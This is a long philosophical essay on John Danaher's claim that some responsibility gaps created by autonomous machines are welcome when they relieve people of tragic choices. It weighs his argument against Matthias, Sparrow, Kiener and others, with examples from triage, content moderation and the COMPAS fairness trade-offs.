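# Danaher's argument that some responsibility gaps left by autonomous machines are welcome

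## What a responsibility gap is, and why most writers want it closed

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes an outcome, harmful or beneficial, for which neither the machine nor any human properly bears responsibility. Philosophers have discussed such gaps since 2004, first about learning software in general and later about autonomous weapons, driverless cars, medicine and public administration. For example, two hospital patients need a ventilator and only one is free. A system that has learned from past records how to weigh age, illness and prospects assigns the ventilator to one patient, and the other dies. Nobody can sensibly blame the software. Its programmers did not choose the ranking, the doctors did not make it, and the managers who bought the system could not have foreseen it. The dead patient's family want to know who is responsible for the decision, but there may be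 no such person.

Most writers on the subject regard a responsibility gap as a defect to repair. John Danaher, a legal scholar at NUI Galway, argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some gaps are welcome. His reason is that a machine can spare people the burden of a tragic choice, one in which every option leaves some moral demand unmet, provided nobody then insists on finding a human to answer for the result. He does not hold that gaps are good in general, or that handing decisions to machines is always good.

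"Responsibility" has two senses in this debate. Backward-looking responsibility, which the family's question is about, means answering for what has happened, through blame, explanation, punishment or compensation. Forward-looking responsibility means having, or taking on, the duty to decide well and to prevent harm, as when we ask whose job it was to choose between the patients. Danaher applies the argument mainly to forward-looking responsibility but thinks it extends to the backward-looking kind, since people who had no duty to make a choice are poor targets for blame afterwards. The literature on responsibility gaps began with blame.

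### How a learning machine opens a gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the ordinary rule that responsibility depends on control. A person can justly be held responsible for an action only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives in light of them. The rule applies to machines through the operating manual, which describes what a device will do in normal use and so transfers control of it from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

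A learning machine disrupts the usual way of assigning responsibility to its operator or manufacturer. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the terrain it crosses, stores an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses that record to steer. The rover drives into a hole, though its operator on Earth never commanded it to. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the decision rested on data the rover gathered only after landing. Matthias also describes a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost to the business.

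How much control the programmer loses depends on the technique. With conventional code, the programmer writes every statement and can find and correct any error. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so the designer can only give it test cases and observe what it does. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error while already in use, reduces the designer's control further, because the system learns from its errors and the designer has to permit them. Matthias thinks it doesn't matter whether the designer can foresee the rate of error, since knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't rule out an error by any particular lift.

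Society must therefore either give up learning machines or accept that it cannot justly hold anyone responsible for some of what they do. Matthias considers giving them up unrealistic because simple, checkable programs can no longer handle tasks such as traffic control and automated diagnosis. He concludes that morality and law must find some way to deal with the gap.

The same paper also contains a harmless case of nobody being responsible. A technician steers an ordinary rover by remote control, through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. The mere absence of a culprit, then, cannot be what makes a gap troubling. Johannes Himmelreich's definition of 2019, which Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*,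 quote and adopt, helps to mark the difference. It has three parts:

1. A "merely minimal agent" does something. Such an agent can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be responsible for its actions; Himmelreich's examples include autonomous weapons and computer programs.
2. Nobody else is fully responsible for what it did.
3. If a normal human had done the same thing, that human would have been responsible for it.

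The sandstorm case fails this test, because no artificial agent acted and the human who did act had an excuse. Himmelreich means the definition to cover only one type of gap, but under its last condition, the hospital case involves a gap only if a doctor who made the same allocation would have been responsible for it. Danaher doubts that people ought to answer for the outcomes of tragic choices. To the extent that he is right, it is less clear what responsibility is lost when the machine makes the choice.

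### Sparrow's argument from war

Most of Matthias's examples are mild, but Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There was no targeting error. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but they do not justify the killing. A human pilot who did the same would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

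The programmers might be responsible. But if they told the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever sent it into battle took on the risk. A deeper problem is that a system that learns from its surroundings can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow argues that blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

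Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. The officer accepts the risk when ordering the weapon into action, just as an officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss. Sparrow grants that this works for the weapons in use in 2007. It stops working once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then be punished for decisions that someone or something else made.

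Sparrow argues that the machine itself can be held responsible only if it can be punished, and that it can be punished only if it can suffer. Its suffering would have to move people, so that they would feel they owed it redress if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to remain, for the foreseeable future, like child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not control them but understand too little to be responsible.

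Sparrow rules the weapons out because nobody can be held responsible for the deaths they cause, and he claims that *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs conduct in the fighting, requires someone who can answer for each death. He argues that killing with nobody answerable treats the enemy like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons. Courts also cannot prosecute war crimes without identifiable culprits, and armies would fight with that in mind. Sparrow accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he thinks it is unethical to use a weapon that *typically* has this effect.

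The weakest part of Sparrow's argument is probably its claim about the commander. Schieman replies in *The Soldier's Share* that the existing morality of war is enough to determine blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. And an officer who knowingly releases an unpredictable weapon does seem to have done something worth answering for, even if the machine chose the particular target. Sparrow's point about the relatives is harder to dismiss, and it also applies outside war, since the family in the hospital could say much the same.

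### Four gaps and a remedy

Matthias and Sparrow both wrote about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that a gap in blame is only one of at least four kinds of responsibility gap.

A *culpability gap* arises when nobody deserves blame for a harm. In a crash involving an automated car, the driver, the car maker, a software supplier, a machine-learning firm and a licensing agency may all have played a part, and each may have a legitimate excuse. If such excuses become routine, people have less reason to take care, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may angrily blame a scapegoat.

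A *moral accountability gap* arises when one person cannot give another an explanation she owes them. For example, a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system she cannot interpret cannot tell her patient why she reached the diagnosis. When the person who owes the explanation is a public official, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the gap a *public accountability gap*. Caseworkers in public agencies used to have considerable discretion and dealt with citizens face to face. Digital decision systems have shifted much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies that cannot or will not disclose how their systems work.

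The *active responsibility gap* is the forward-looking one. It arises when people who design or use a system do not see that they have a duty to prevent harm, or see it but lack the ability or will to act on it. One example is a manager who sincerely believes that a product's effects on privacy are none of her business. Another is a soldier who knows the law of war but has not been trained to use a new weapon lawfully.

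Large bureaucracies and corporations, in which many people each contribute a little to a decision, produced responsibility gaps long before learning machines did. One kind of gap can also occur without the others. This matters for Danaher's thesis because a person could be glad that nobody takes the blame for the ventilator decision and still want a doctor to be able to explain it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour a remedy called "meaningful human control", which Santoni de Sio had developed earlier with Jeroen van den Hoven. It applies to the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines, and sets two conditions. *Tracking* requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts in its environment. *Tracing* requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in the system's design, development or use understands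 what the system can and cannot do, recognises that others may rightly hold her accountable for its behaviour, and is able to live up to that role.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate tracking with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The legal process concentrated on the operator on board, who could have intervened and did not. Tracking brings in others whose reasons the car's behaviour reflected: Uber, which wanted to test features that were not yet safe on public roads, and the state authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. Tracing is meant to prevent cases where managers have the technical capacity to avoid accidents but not the motivation, while drivers have the motivation but not the skill. Both are demands on design that close gaps only if someone meets them in advance, so they do little for the victims of a system built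 without them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also leave the detailed development of the approach to future work.

These three papers all appeared before Danaher's article and represent the consensus it opposes. Danaher observes that most contributors, despite their differences, see gaps as a problem because they think responsibility is good. Some value retribution for its own sake, others want victims compensated, and nearly everyone admires people who take their obligations seriously. Many also fear that machines will give people a convenient way to shirk. The consensus is looser than it may sound, since Santoni de Sio and Mecacci concede that culpability is not worth pursuing at all costs and that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable. Danaher goes further and argues that a gap can be an advantage.

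### Writers who see no gap, or no problem

A minority of writers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, opposes both the pessimists who would halt autonomous systems and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap. As Danaher reports the argument, either responsibility traces back to a human, who can answer for what the machine did, or it traces back to nobody, in which case the demand for a culprit was unfounded and nothing is missing. The second half of this argument comes close to Danaher's own position, since both writers deny that someone must always answer. But Danaher thinks that there is a gap and that it can do people good.

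Others rely on tracing alone. A drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink. Munch and colleagues name Peter Königs, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp among those who question whether gaps are possible, arguing that whoever chose to deploy a system bears at least part of the responsibility for what it does. Partial responsibility may not fill the gap, though. Under Himmelreich's definition, the test is whether anyone is *fully* responsible, and deciding to install a ventilator system is very different from making a decision about a particular patient.

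A milder view is that gaps exist but do not matter much. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in a 2016 paper that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would treat robots the same way, with the tolerance for failure set as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that nobody yet knows what reasonable precautions are for systems this hard to predict, and that leaving engineers to decide would let them judge their own conduct.

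In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2024) trace some of this disagreement to a dispute that predates the technology, over whether people are responsible because they have capacities such as control and knowledge, or because of the social practices by which others hold them responsible. Sparrow's argument and Matthias's emphasis on control both rest on capacities. Oimann and Tollon found no author who grounds responsibility in social practices and also believes in gaps.

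Maximilian Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. The responsibility he has in mind is strict moral answerability, which means that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that sort, even if she did nothing wrong. His model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous to walk away, and the parents are entitled to an account of what happened.

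With AI, many people are in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and the software mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car crashes, which neither choice alone would have caused, and both Carol and Dan must answer for it. One person's responsibility of this sort does not shrink when others share it, so adding testers, regulators and designers only adds people who owe an explanation.

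Kiener has partly changed the subject, because Matthias was worried about blame, and many people can be answerable for a harm even when nobody is to blame for it. The view is still uncomfortable for Danaher. If Kiener is right, the hospital's managers and the system's designers may each owe the dead patient's family an answer, even if they are blameless. The answer can be short. Kiener thinks it may be enough for the lorry driver to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

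## Tragic choices and three ways of coping with them

Unlike Kiener's lorry driver, who had bad luck but no hard choice to make, a physician who has time to save only one of two patients will fail someone whatever she chooses. Danaher's first premise is that such choices are common, and his second is that people cope with them in three ways, each with serious drawbacks.

### What makes a choice tragic

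Danaher defines a tragic choice as a moral conflict in which two or more obligations or values compete and no decision can reconcile them. Such a choice leaves a *moral remainder*, meaning an obligation, regret or guilt that survives even when the choice was defensible. He takes the idea from the philosophers Bernard Williams and Lisa Tessman. Tessman distinguishes dilemmas from ordinary moral conflicts, such as when someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch comes across an injured stranger. In that case, the duty to help overrides the promise. In a dilemma, the person cannot meet both obligations and neither seems to override the other.

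In Danaher's main example, a physician has two patients, aged 80 and 50, but only enough time and resources to save one. Ordinarily she would have a duty to save both. There are two well-known arguments that she does not face a dilemma.

One objection relies on the principle that "ought implies can", which means that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. The physician cannot save both patients, so the critic concludes that she has no duty to save both and leaves no duty unmet. This argument is incomplete, because she can save either patient, just not both. To show that one of her two duties disappears, the critic must also assume that a duty to do one thing and a duty to do another make up a single duty to do both. Williams rejected that assumption. Without it, the physician may have two duties, each of which she could fulfil, and be unable to avoid breaking one.

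According to the other argument, moral obligations do conflict, but the consequences determine which one takes priority. Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Suppose the younger patient can expect 25 QALYs and the older patient six. Saving the younger patient gains 19 more, so on this argument the physician ought to do that. Danaher calls this a simplistic version, since real triage rules are more contested.

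Williams replies that both arguments treat a moral conflict like a conflict of beliefs. Danaher uses his own wedding as an example of the latter: if he believes that he married on a Friday, but finds that the date on the certificate was a Saturday, he gives up the first belief. But a desire can persist after he chooses against it. If he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and at New York University, and picks Aruba, he may enjoy the holiday and still wish he had gone to New York. Williams thinks moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire. The physician who saves one patient still feels that she failed the other, and no calculation of QALYs removes the feeling.

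But lingering guilt or grief is weak evidence that an obligation remains. Kiener's lorry driver may feel terrible guilt without having done anything wrong, and the physician might grieve for the 80-year-old even if she had owed him nothing more. Danaher concedes that the argument is largely intuitive, and he takes two further points in its support from Tessman.

One reason some choices are tragic is that values are plural. Freedom, security, health and equality do not seem to reduce to a single scale, so a gain in one does not cancel a loss in another. Another reason is that each person is unique and equally valuable. Saving a 50-year-old patient does not fulfil the duty to an 80-year-old patient, much as paying one creditor does not settle a debt to another. The first reason applies better to public budgets, for instance when a government must divide money between hospitals and schools.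 The second matters more in triage, where both patients have the same thing at stake. Both reasons are open to dispute, since different values may still be comparable, and anyone who allocates treatment by quality-adjusted life years arguably denies that every patient has an equal claim.

### Is it enough that choices seem tragic?

Danaher does not try to settle these disputes, because he thinks it may be enough that choices *seem* tragic to people, or that people are unsure. Someone who cannot say whether freedom matters more than well-being could adopt a rule for deciding under moral uncertainty, but she would still wonder whether it was the right rule. Only "moral ideologues", who are convinced that they have a complete ranking of moral priorities, are likely to escape the problem entirely. In a footnote, Danaher adds that new technologies may create more tragic choices by making people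 less certain of what is right.

This fallback is not enough to support his argument. If having to choose makes people suffer, that is a reason to relieve their suffering, but it doesn't follow that nobody should answer for the result. Suppose the QALY argument is correct and the physician, sincerely torn, saves the 80-year-old. She has made a mistake. Her uncertainty may excuse her from blame, but she still had a duty to decide well, and she still owes the other patient's family an explanation, just as we expect judges to give reasons even when they are unsure.

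So a merely psychological premise supports leniency. The stronger conclusion, that it is wrong to expect anyone to take responsibility for the choice, seems to require real dilemmas, and even these may not be enough. If an obligation to the dead patient remains after the choice, the physician may owe the family at least an apology or an account of what she did, which is itself a kind of backward-looking responsibility.

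### Evidence that choosing hurts

The psychological claim has some experimental support. Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009), in *Tragic Choices*, analysed 19 interviews with parents whose newborns had died after life support was withdrawn or limited. Parents had made the decision in the nine American cases, and physicians in the ten French ones. The American parents often spoke of guilt, and one mother said she felt she had "played a part in an execution". None of the French parents mentioned guilt. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the French hospitals also offered more continuity of care, and people in the two countries may differ in how much they trust doctors.

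Botti and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which students at Cornell University imagined being the parents of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator after a brain haemorrhage. She would die if treatment stopped. If it continued, she had a 40% chance of dying and a 60% chance of surviving with severe impairments, unable to speak or walk. In the first experiment, some of the 177 students made the choice themselves. Others read that the doctors had explained both options and decided to withdraw treatment. Students who chose withdrawal rated their negative emotions at 7.35 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.61 for those who read that the doctors had chosen it.

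The choosers were also more confident that the decision was right. This fits Williams's idea of a remainder better than it fits an explanation based on uncertainty. In a second experiment, with 146 students, the doctors continued the treatment instead, and choosers again felt worse, whichever option the students preferred.

The effect was modest, at less than one point, in an imagined case that distressed every group. It also depended on what people knew. A third group in the first experiment read only that the doctors had decided to withdraw treatment, with no mention of an alternative, and they felt as bad as the choosers. Giving the choice to a system that cannot explain itself may therefore not spare people distress.

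### Three ways of coping

Danaher names three strategies and thinks none of them ideal. In the triage case they would look roughly like this:

| Strategy | What the physician does | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusionism | Persuades herself that she owed the other patient nothing | Less distress; she can keep working | Self-deception, which may collapse |
| Delegation | Has a committee, a coin or a machine choose | Someone or something else carries the burden | An overburdened delegate; loss of moral skill |
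| Responsibilisation | Chooses, and accepts responsibility for the choice | Honesty; practice in moral judgement | Distress; excessive or misdirected blame |

Illusionism relies on common mental habits. People notice evidence that suits them and keep different parts of their lives separate, so someone can worry about climate change and still take long-haul flights. People often explain the conflict away when others point it out. The strategy rewards ignorance, and it is fragile because someone repeatedly confronted with the conflict may eventually stop believing the excuse. But it also prevents paralysis. For example, a physician who dwelt on every patient she could not save might be unable to treat the next one.

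Danaher counts the philosophical arguments against dilemmas as a sophisticated form of illusionism. In doing so, he assumes the arguments are wrong, which his fallback position was supposed to leave open. If the QALY argument is sound, a physician who accepts it and is untroubled by the choice is not under an illusion.

The third experiment by Botti and colleagues, with 145 students, suggests that a change of description can bring a lot of comfort. When the doctors added that in their opinion there was "nothing else to be done" but withdraw treatment, students who made the choice felt no worse than those who did not. This is honest reassurance if the doctors mean it, but if they exaggerate to spare the parents, they are practising illusionism on the parents' behalf. Either way, the parents can make the decision without the extra distress, so delegation is not the only source of relief.

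Delegation can be reasoned, as when a lawyer weighs up a case for a client, or random, as when someone tosses a coin. In discussions of public decision-making, delegation usually comes with the condition that whoever delegates stays accountable for what the delegate decides. Danaher leaves out this condition. He can define the term this way, but the definition cannot show that accountability ends.

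His best example of delegation comes from law. Two farmers want to divide a common field fairly but disagree about what would be fair, so they ask an arbitrator to decide how to divide it. They then follow the ruling in place of their own judgement. If the arbitrator only told them to divide the field fairly, they would still have to work out what was fair. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called this the "service conception" of authority: an authority mediates between people and the reasons that apply to them, so that they don't have to weigh those reasons themselves. Many found the account implausible, as Raz later acknowledged in *The Problem of Authority*, where he modified and defended it.

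The example supports Danaher only in part. For Raz, an authority is normally legitimate if people follow the reasons that apply to them better by obeying it than by judging for themselves. In a true dilemma, there may be no better answer for the arbitrator to find. The ruling can still usefully end the quarrel, but so could a coin toss. The farmers can also ask the arbitrator to explain the ruling, so responsibility has passed to another person rather than disappeared.

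Delegation has two main drawbacks. It can concentrate the burden on a few people, such as the moderators who review traumatic material for social media companies. It can also weaken the moral judgement of those who delegate, because people who never work through hard choices may lose the ability to do so and may start handing over easier choices too.

People who dislike making a tragic choice don't necessarily want to give it up. In the first Cornell experiment, participants who had to decide rated their liking for it at only 1.60 out of nine, but their wish that the doctors had decided at just 2.74. Students who knew both options and had no say showed more interest in switching roles, at 4.76. Nobody in these experiments delegated the decision, though, because the doctors simply took it. Botti and colleagues point out that handing a choice to a physician is itself a decision, so people who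 delegate may feel less relief than people who never had a choice.

Most people would probably recommend responsibilisation. It means facing the conflict honestly, and it gives people practice in judging and answering for what they do. Danaher worries that people blame too quickly and too harshly. Tragic choices make this worse, because whichever patient the physician saves, somebody can argue that she should have saved the other. Critics may then punish her for not sharing their moral intuitions.

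Machines add the danger of blaming the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had little control, and this protects the technological system.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but designers had given them misleading instruments, and managers had ignored recurring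 faults and cut corners on testing.

This is good evidence that a rush to find someone responsible can produce a scapegoat, but weaker evidence for welcoming a responsibility gap. The operators misread their situation rather than facing a tragic choice, and Elish wants investigators to look further, at the designers, managers and regulators who had more control.

### Sharing responsibility, or giving up blame

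Two later papers take these ideas in opposite directions. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, recommend responsibilisation for medical systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect. They imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant, while a diagnostic system with a better record rates it benign with high confidence. He defers to the system and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer.

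Lang and colleagues admit that they are stretching Danaher's term, since the radiologist was not torn between two obligations. He had to act on incomplete knowledge, and only the outcome was tragic. They propose that the people involved volunteer to share the responsibility that would otherwise belong to nobody. Clinicians and hospitals would take responsibility for explaining the system's recommendations to patients and answering for any harm, and developers for anticipating errors and preventing their recurrence. The radiologist might tell the family that he relied on a system that rarely makes mistakes, that this caused grave harm, and that he is sorry to have failed in his duty as a doctor.

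Lang and colleagues use Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation" to explain why a blameless radiologist should take responsibility. In such a situation, the only alternative to an especially praiseworthy act is a wrong but blameless one. They argue that refusing responsibility would be wrong because everyone involved knowingly accepted a system whose workings they could not see. One objection is that the radiologist ought to follow the more accurate system, yet must bear a burden for having done so. They reply that such cases are harsh, and that sharing responsibility reduces the burden on each person.

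Sharing the burden makes it lighter but doesn't show that anyone deserves it. And if the hospital and the developers knowingly accepted the risk, they seem to bear ordinary responsibility for that decision and don't need to volunteer for it. The proposal is more convincing as an account of what a good doctor would say to the family. It doesn't refute Danaher, because the tumour was malignant and so there was a right answer, whereas a tragic choice may not have one.

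Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, doubts that taking responsibility in this way is legitimate or useful. Accepting blame for something one cannot control does not give one control over it, and often leads to helplessness. Gogoshin draws on philosophers who are sceptical that anyone deserves blame, and argues that most writers on responsibility gaps take the benefits of blame for granted and ignore its harms, though a footnote lists Danaher among the rare exceptions.

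The main practical example is the philosopher Bruce Waller's account of Toyota. Managers at first punished or fired workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid small defects until they became large ones. The company later treated reports of problems as contributions and looked for causes in the whole process, and the quality of its cars improved greatly. Waller reports a similar change in air traffic control, where errors fell sharply. Both organisations also changed how they investigated problems, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from dropping blame.

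If this scepticism is right, a gap in blame is no great loss whether or not the choice is tragic, and Danaher's first premise becomes unnecessary. But Gogoshin wants *more* forward-looking responsibility, with the people who have a stake in a system taking charge before anyone uses it, knowing how often it fails, and consenting to its use. Danaher thinks that for some choices people are better off without the duty to decide. The Toyota example doesn't help settle that disagreement, because a defect on an assembly line is an error that someone can find and fix, whereas the physician who saved one patient and lost the other may have made no error.

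## How a machine is supposed to lower the cost of delegating

A physician who made no error may still suffer from having had to choose, and so may a colleague who chooses for her. Danaher's third premise is that a machine would not. In the ventilator case, his argument goes as follows:

1. Delegating a tragic choice relieves the person who would otherwise have to make it. The physician no longer has to choose between her patients.
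2. A human delegate then carries the burden. A committee that makes such choices for the whole hospital also takes on the distress.
3. A machine can make the choice without suffering.
4. People lose this saving if they go on looking for a human to answer for the result, because the burden then falls on whomever they find.
5. Anyone who wants the saving must therefore accept a responsibility gap.

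Danaher calls this *reduced-cost delegation*. How much it helps depends on how much a human delegate would have suffered. The arbitrator who divides the farmers' field has no stake in it and may not be troubled by the decision at all. The fourth step is also too strong, because much of the benefit doesn't require a responsibility gap. If the hospital's board publicly answers for the system, the board carries some of the burden, but the physician still doesn't have to choose at the bedside, and no committee has to choose night after night.

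Danaher argues that delegating to a machine helps mainly by relieving people of forward-looking responsibility, more than by sparing them blame. The relief comes when they can tell themselves and others that the choice was not theirs to make. A physician who still believes that choosing was her job may feel that she shirked it, even if nobody reproaches her. So a hospital could promise never to blame its doctors and still fail to give them this relief.

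Danaher adds four caveats. The argument covers only tragic choices, though he thinks many decisions about scarce public resources qualify. People should delegate only when they are confident that the system is reliable and takes the moral trade-offs into account. Delegation can still weaken moral skill, and how much is too much depends on which choices a society finds hardest and how much practice its members still get. Finally, the machine must be unable to suffer, which Danaher considered a safe assumption about 2022 technology. If a machine felt distress at choosing, delegating to it might still make sense, but it would not lower the cost.

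Reliability is the hardest of these demands to meet. A hospital can check a diagnostic system against biopsy results, but a true dilemma has no right answer to check the system's choice against. In a dilemma, "reliable" can only mean something weaker, for example that the system treats like cases alike and never picks an option nobody could defend.

### Content moderators

Danaher's example of an overburdened delegate is the content moderator. Facebook employs thousands of moderators to judge whether posts break its rules. Rebecca Crootof, who has argued elsewhere for closing accountability gaps, accepts the example in a 2022 review for Jotwell, assuming that machines moderate as well as people do. She extends it to drone operators and people who review police body camera footage.

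Machines now do much of this work. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. That figure excludes videos that moderators watched and left up. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was handling half of content review at Meta, which owns Facebook, by June, and that the company aimed for 90% by the end of the year. The target applies to specific content formats, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026).

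But moderation is a poor example of a tragic choice. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator whom Elton interviewed, says the videos she had to watch included rape, terrorism, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. Deciding to remove such videos is rarely difficult, and the harm comes largely from seeing them. A company could have a machine view the videos and remain fully responsible for what it removes and what it leaves up, so sparing moderators this harm doesn't require a responsibility gap.

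Meta plans a similar division of labour. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) says that AI will take on repetitive reviews of graphic content, while people will keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against the disabling of an account and reports to law enforcement. Danaher's argument would favour giving machines at least some of the hard choices that Meta would leave to people.

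Some moderation does involve a conflict of values. A video of a massacre may be both evidence of a crime and propaganda for the killers, and a moderator may feel that she wrongs someone whether she removes it or not. Danaher's argument fits such cases, but the trauma he describes comes from the material rather than the dilemma. Crootof's drone operators are a better example because they take part in killing rather than only watch it. However, Sparrow's point about the relatives of the dead is also strongest in their case.

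Automation has not relieved everyone, either, since TikTok's remaining moderators still watch what the software misses. The journalist Dan Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that layoffs in Ireland and Spain have affected hundreds of workers, while the platforms turn to AI and move part of the work elsewhere, so some of the burden may have passed to other people. Mistakes are also common. IT-Online reports that in the first quarter of 2026 TikTok removed 184 million videos, 178 million of them automatically, and reinstated 8.8 million after further review, though these totals don't show how many of the mistakes the software made.

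### Would a lottery do as well?

Danaher considers the objection that a coin would do if the aim is to hand a tragic choice to something that cannot suffer. He draws this objection from Perry and Zarsky, who argued in 2015 that institutions should sometimes decide by lot when the interests on both sides seem equally weighty and time and resources are short. Suppose three sailors are on a raft that is sinking under their combined weight. If one goes overboard, the other two might survive, but otherwise all three die. Drawing lots is quick and unbiased, and nobody has to judge whose life is worth most.

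Danaher agrees that public bodies should often use lotteries, and he notes that computers can help run large ones. But he thinks many choices require weighing the options rather than leaving the outcome to chance. Dividing a budget between hospitals and medical technologies involves a moral loss whatever the decision, but some options are still better than others. Such choices may also involve more considerations than any human mind can hold, whereas a learning system can find patterns in vast amounts of data.

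This answers the objection but narrows the argument. When the claims are balanced, as on the raft, a lottery gives the same relief more easily, and everyone can see how it works. When they are not, some budgets are better than others, and a health service that adopts a bad one has made a mistake that someone ought to explain. Danaher therefore needs choices in between, where reasons rule out many options without singling out one, and such choices probably exist. A budget that closed every maternity ward would be indefensible, but several budgets that give different priority to cancer care and mental health might all be acceptable. Even then, a health service could rule out the bad budgets, explain why, and draw lots among the rest.

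### Algorithms that expose trade-offs

Another objection is that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore. It comes from a dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary system that some American states have used in decisions about bail and parole. According to *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing a violent crime, based on more than 100 factors. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Others replied that its estimates of the probability of reoffending were equally accurate for both groups.

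Both claims can be true at once. Suppose a simpler system only flags people as likely to reoffend. In each of two groups, it flags 80% of those who reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Everyone flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
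| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally likely to be right in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. In general, let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders the system catches, and *r* the share of its flags that are right. The share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags is then *p*/(1 − *p*) × *c* × (1 − *r*)/*r*. If *c* and *r* are the same for both groups but *p* is different, this share will also differ whenever the system makes any wrong flags. The designer could equalise the rates by wrongly flagging 16 people in group B instead of four, but then only half the flags in that group would be right.

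Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a more general result for scores that estimate probabilities. They set three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group who receive a given score, the share who reoffend matches the probability that the score states.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people who do not reoffend receive the same average score in both groups.
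- *Balance for the positive class*: people who do reoffend receive the same average score in both groups.

No method can satisfy all three unless it predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate. Even satisfying them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal reoffending rates. The result also applies to human decision-makers, so algorithms did not create the conflict.

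Danaher considers this a good formal illustration of how common tragic choices are. The theorem proves that the conditions conflict, but it doesn't prove that each of them is a moral demand. Someone who cares only about calibration faces no dilemma. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which condition to give up.

The objection, which Danaher takes from a 2018 article by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, concerns replacing a judge with an algorithm. A judge makes the compromise in her head, where it mostly goes unquestioned. The algorithm's designers have to state it precisely, so nobody can then pretend that the decision satisfied every demand. On this view, delegating to a machine discourages illusionism and pushes people towards responsibilisation, so it may increase the burden.

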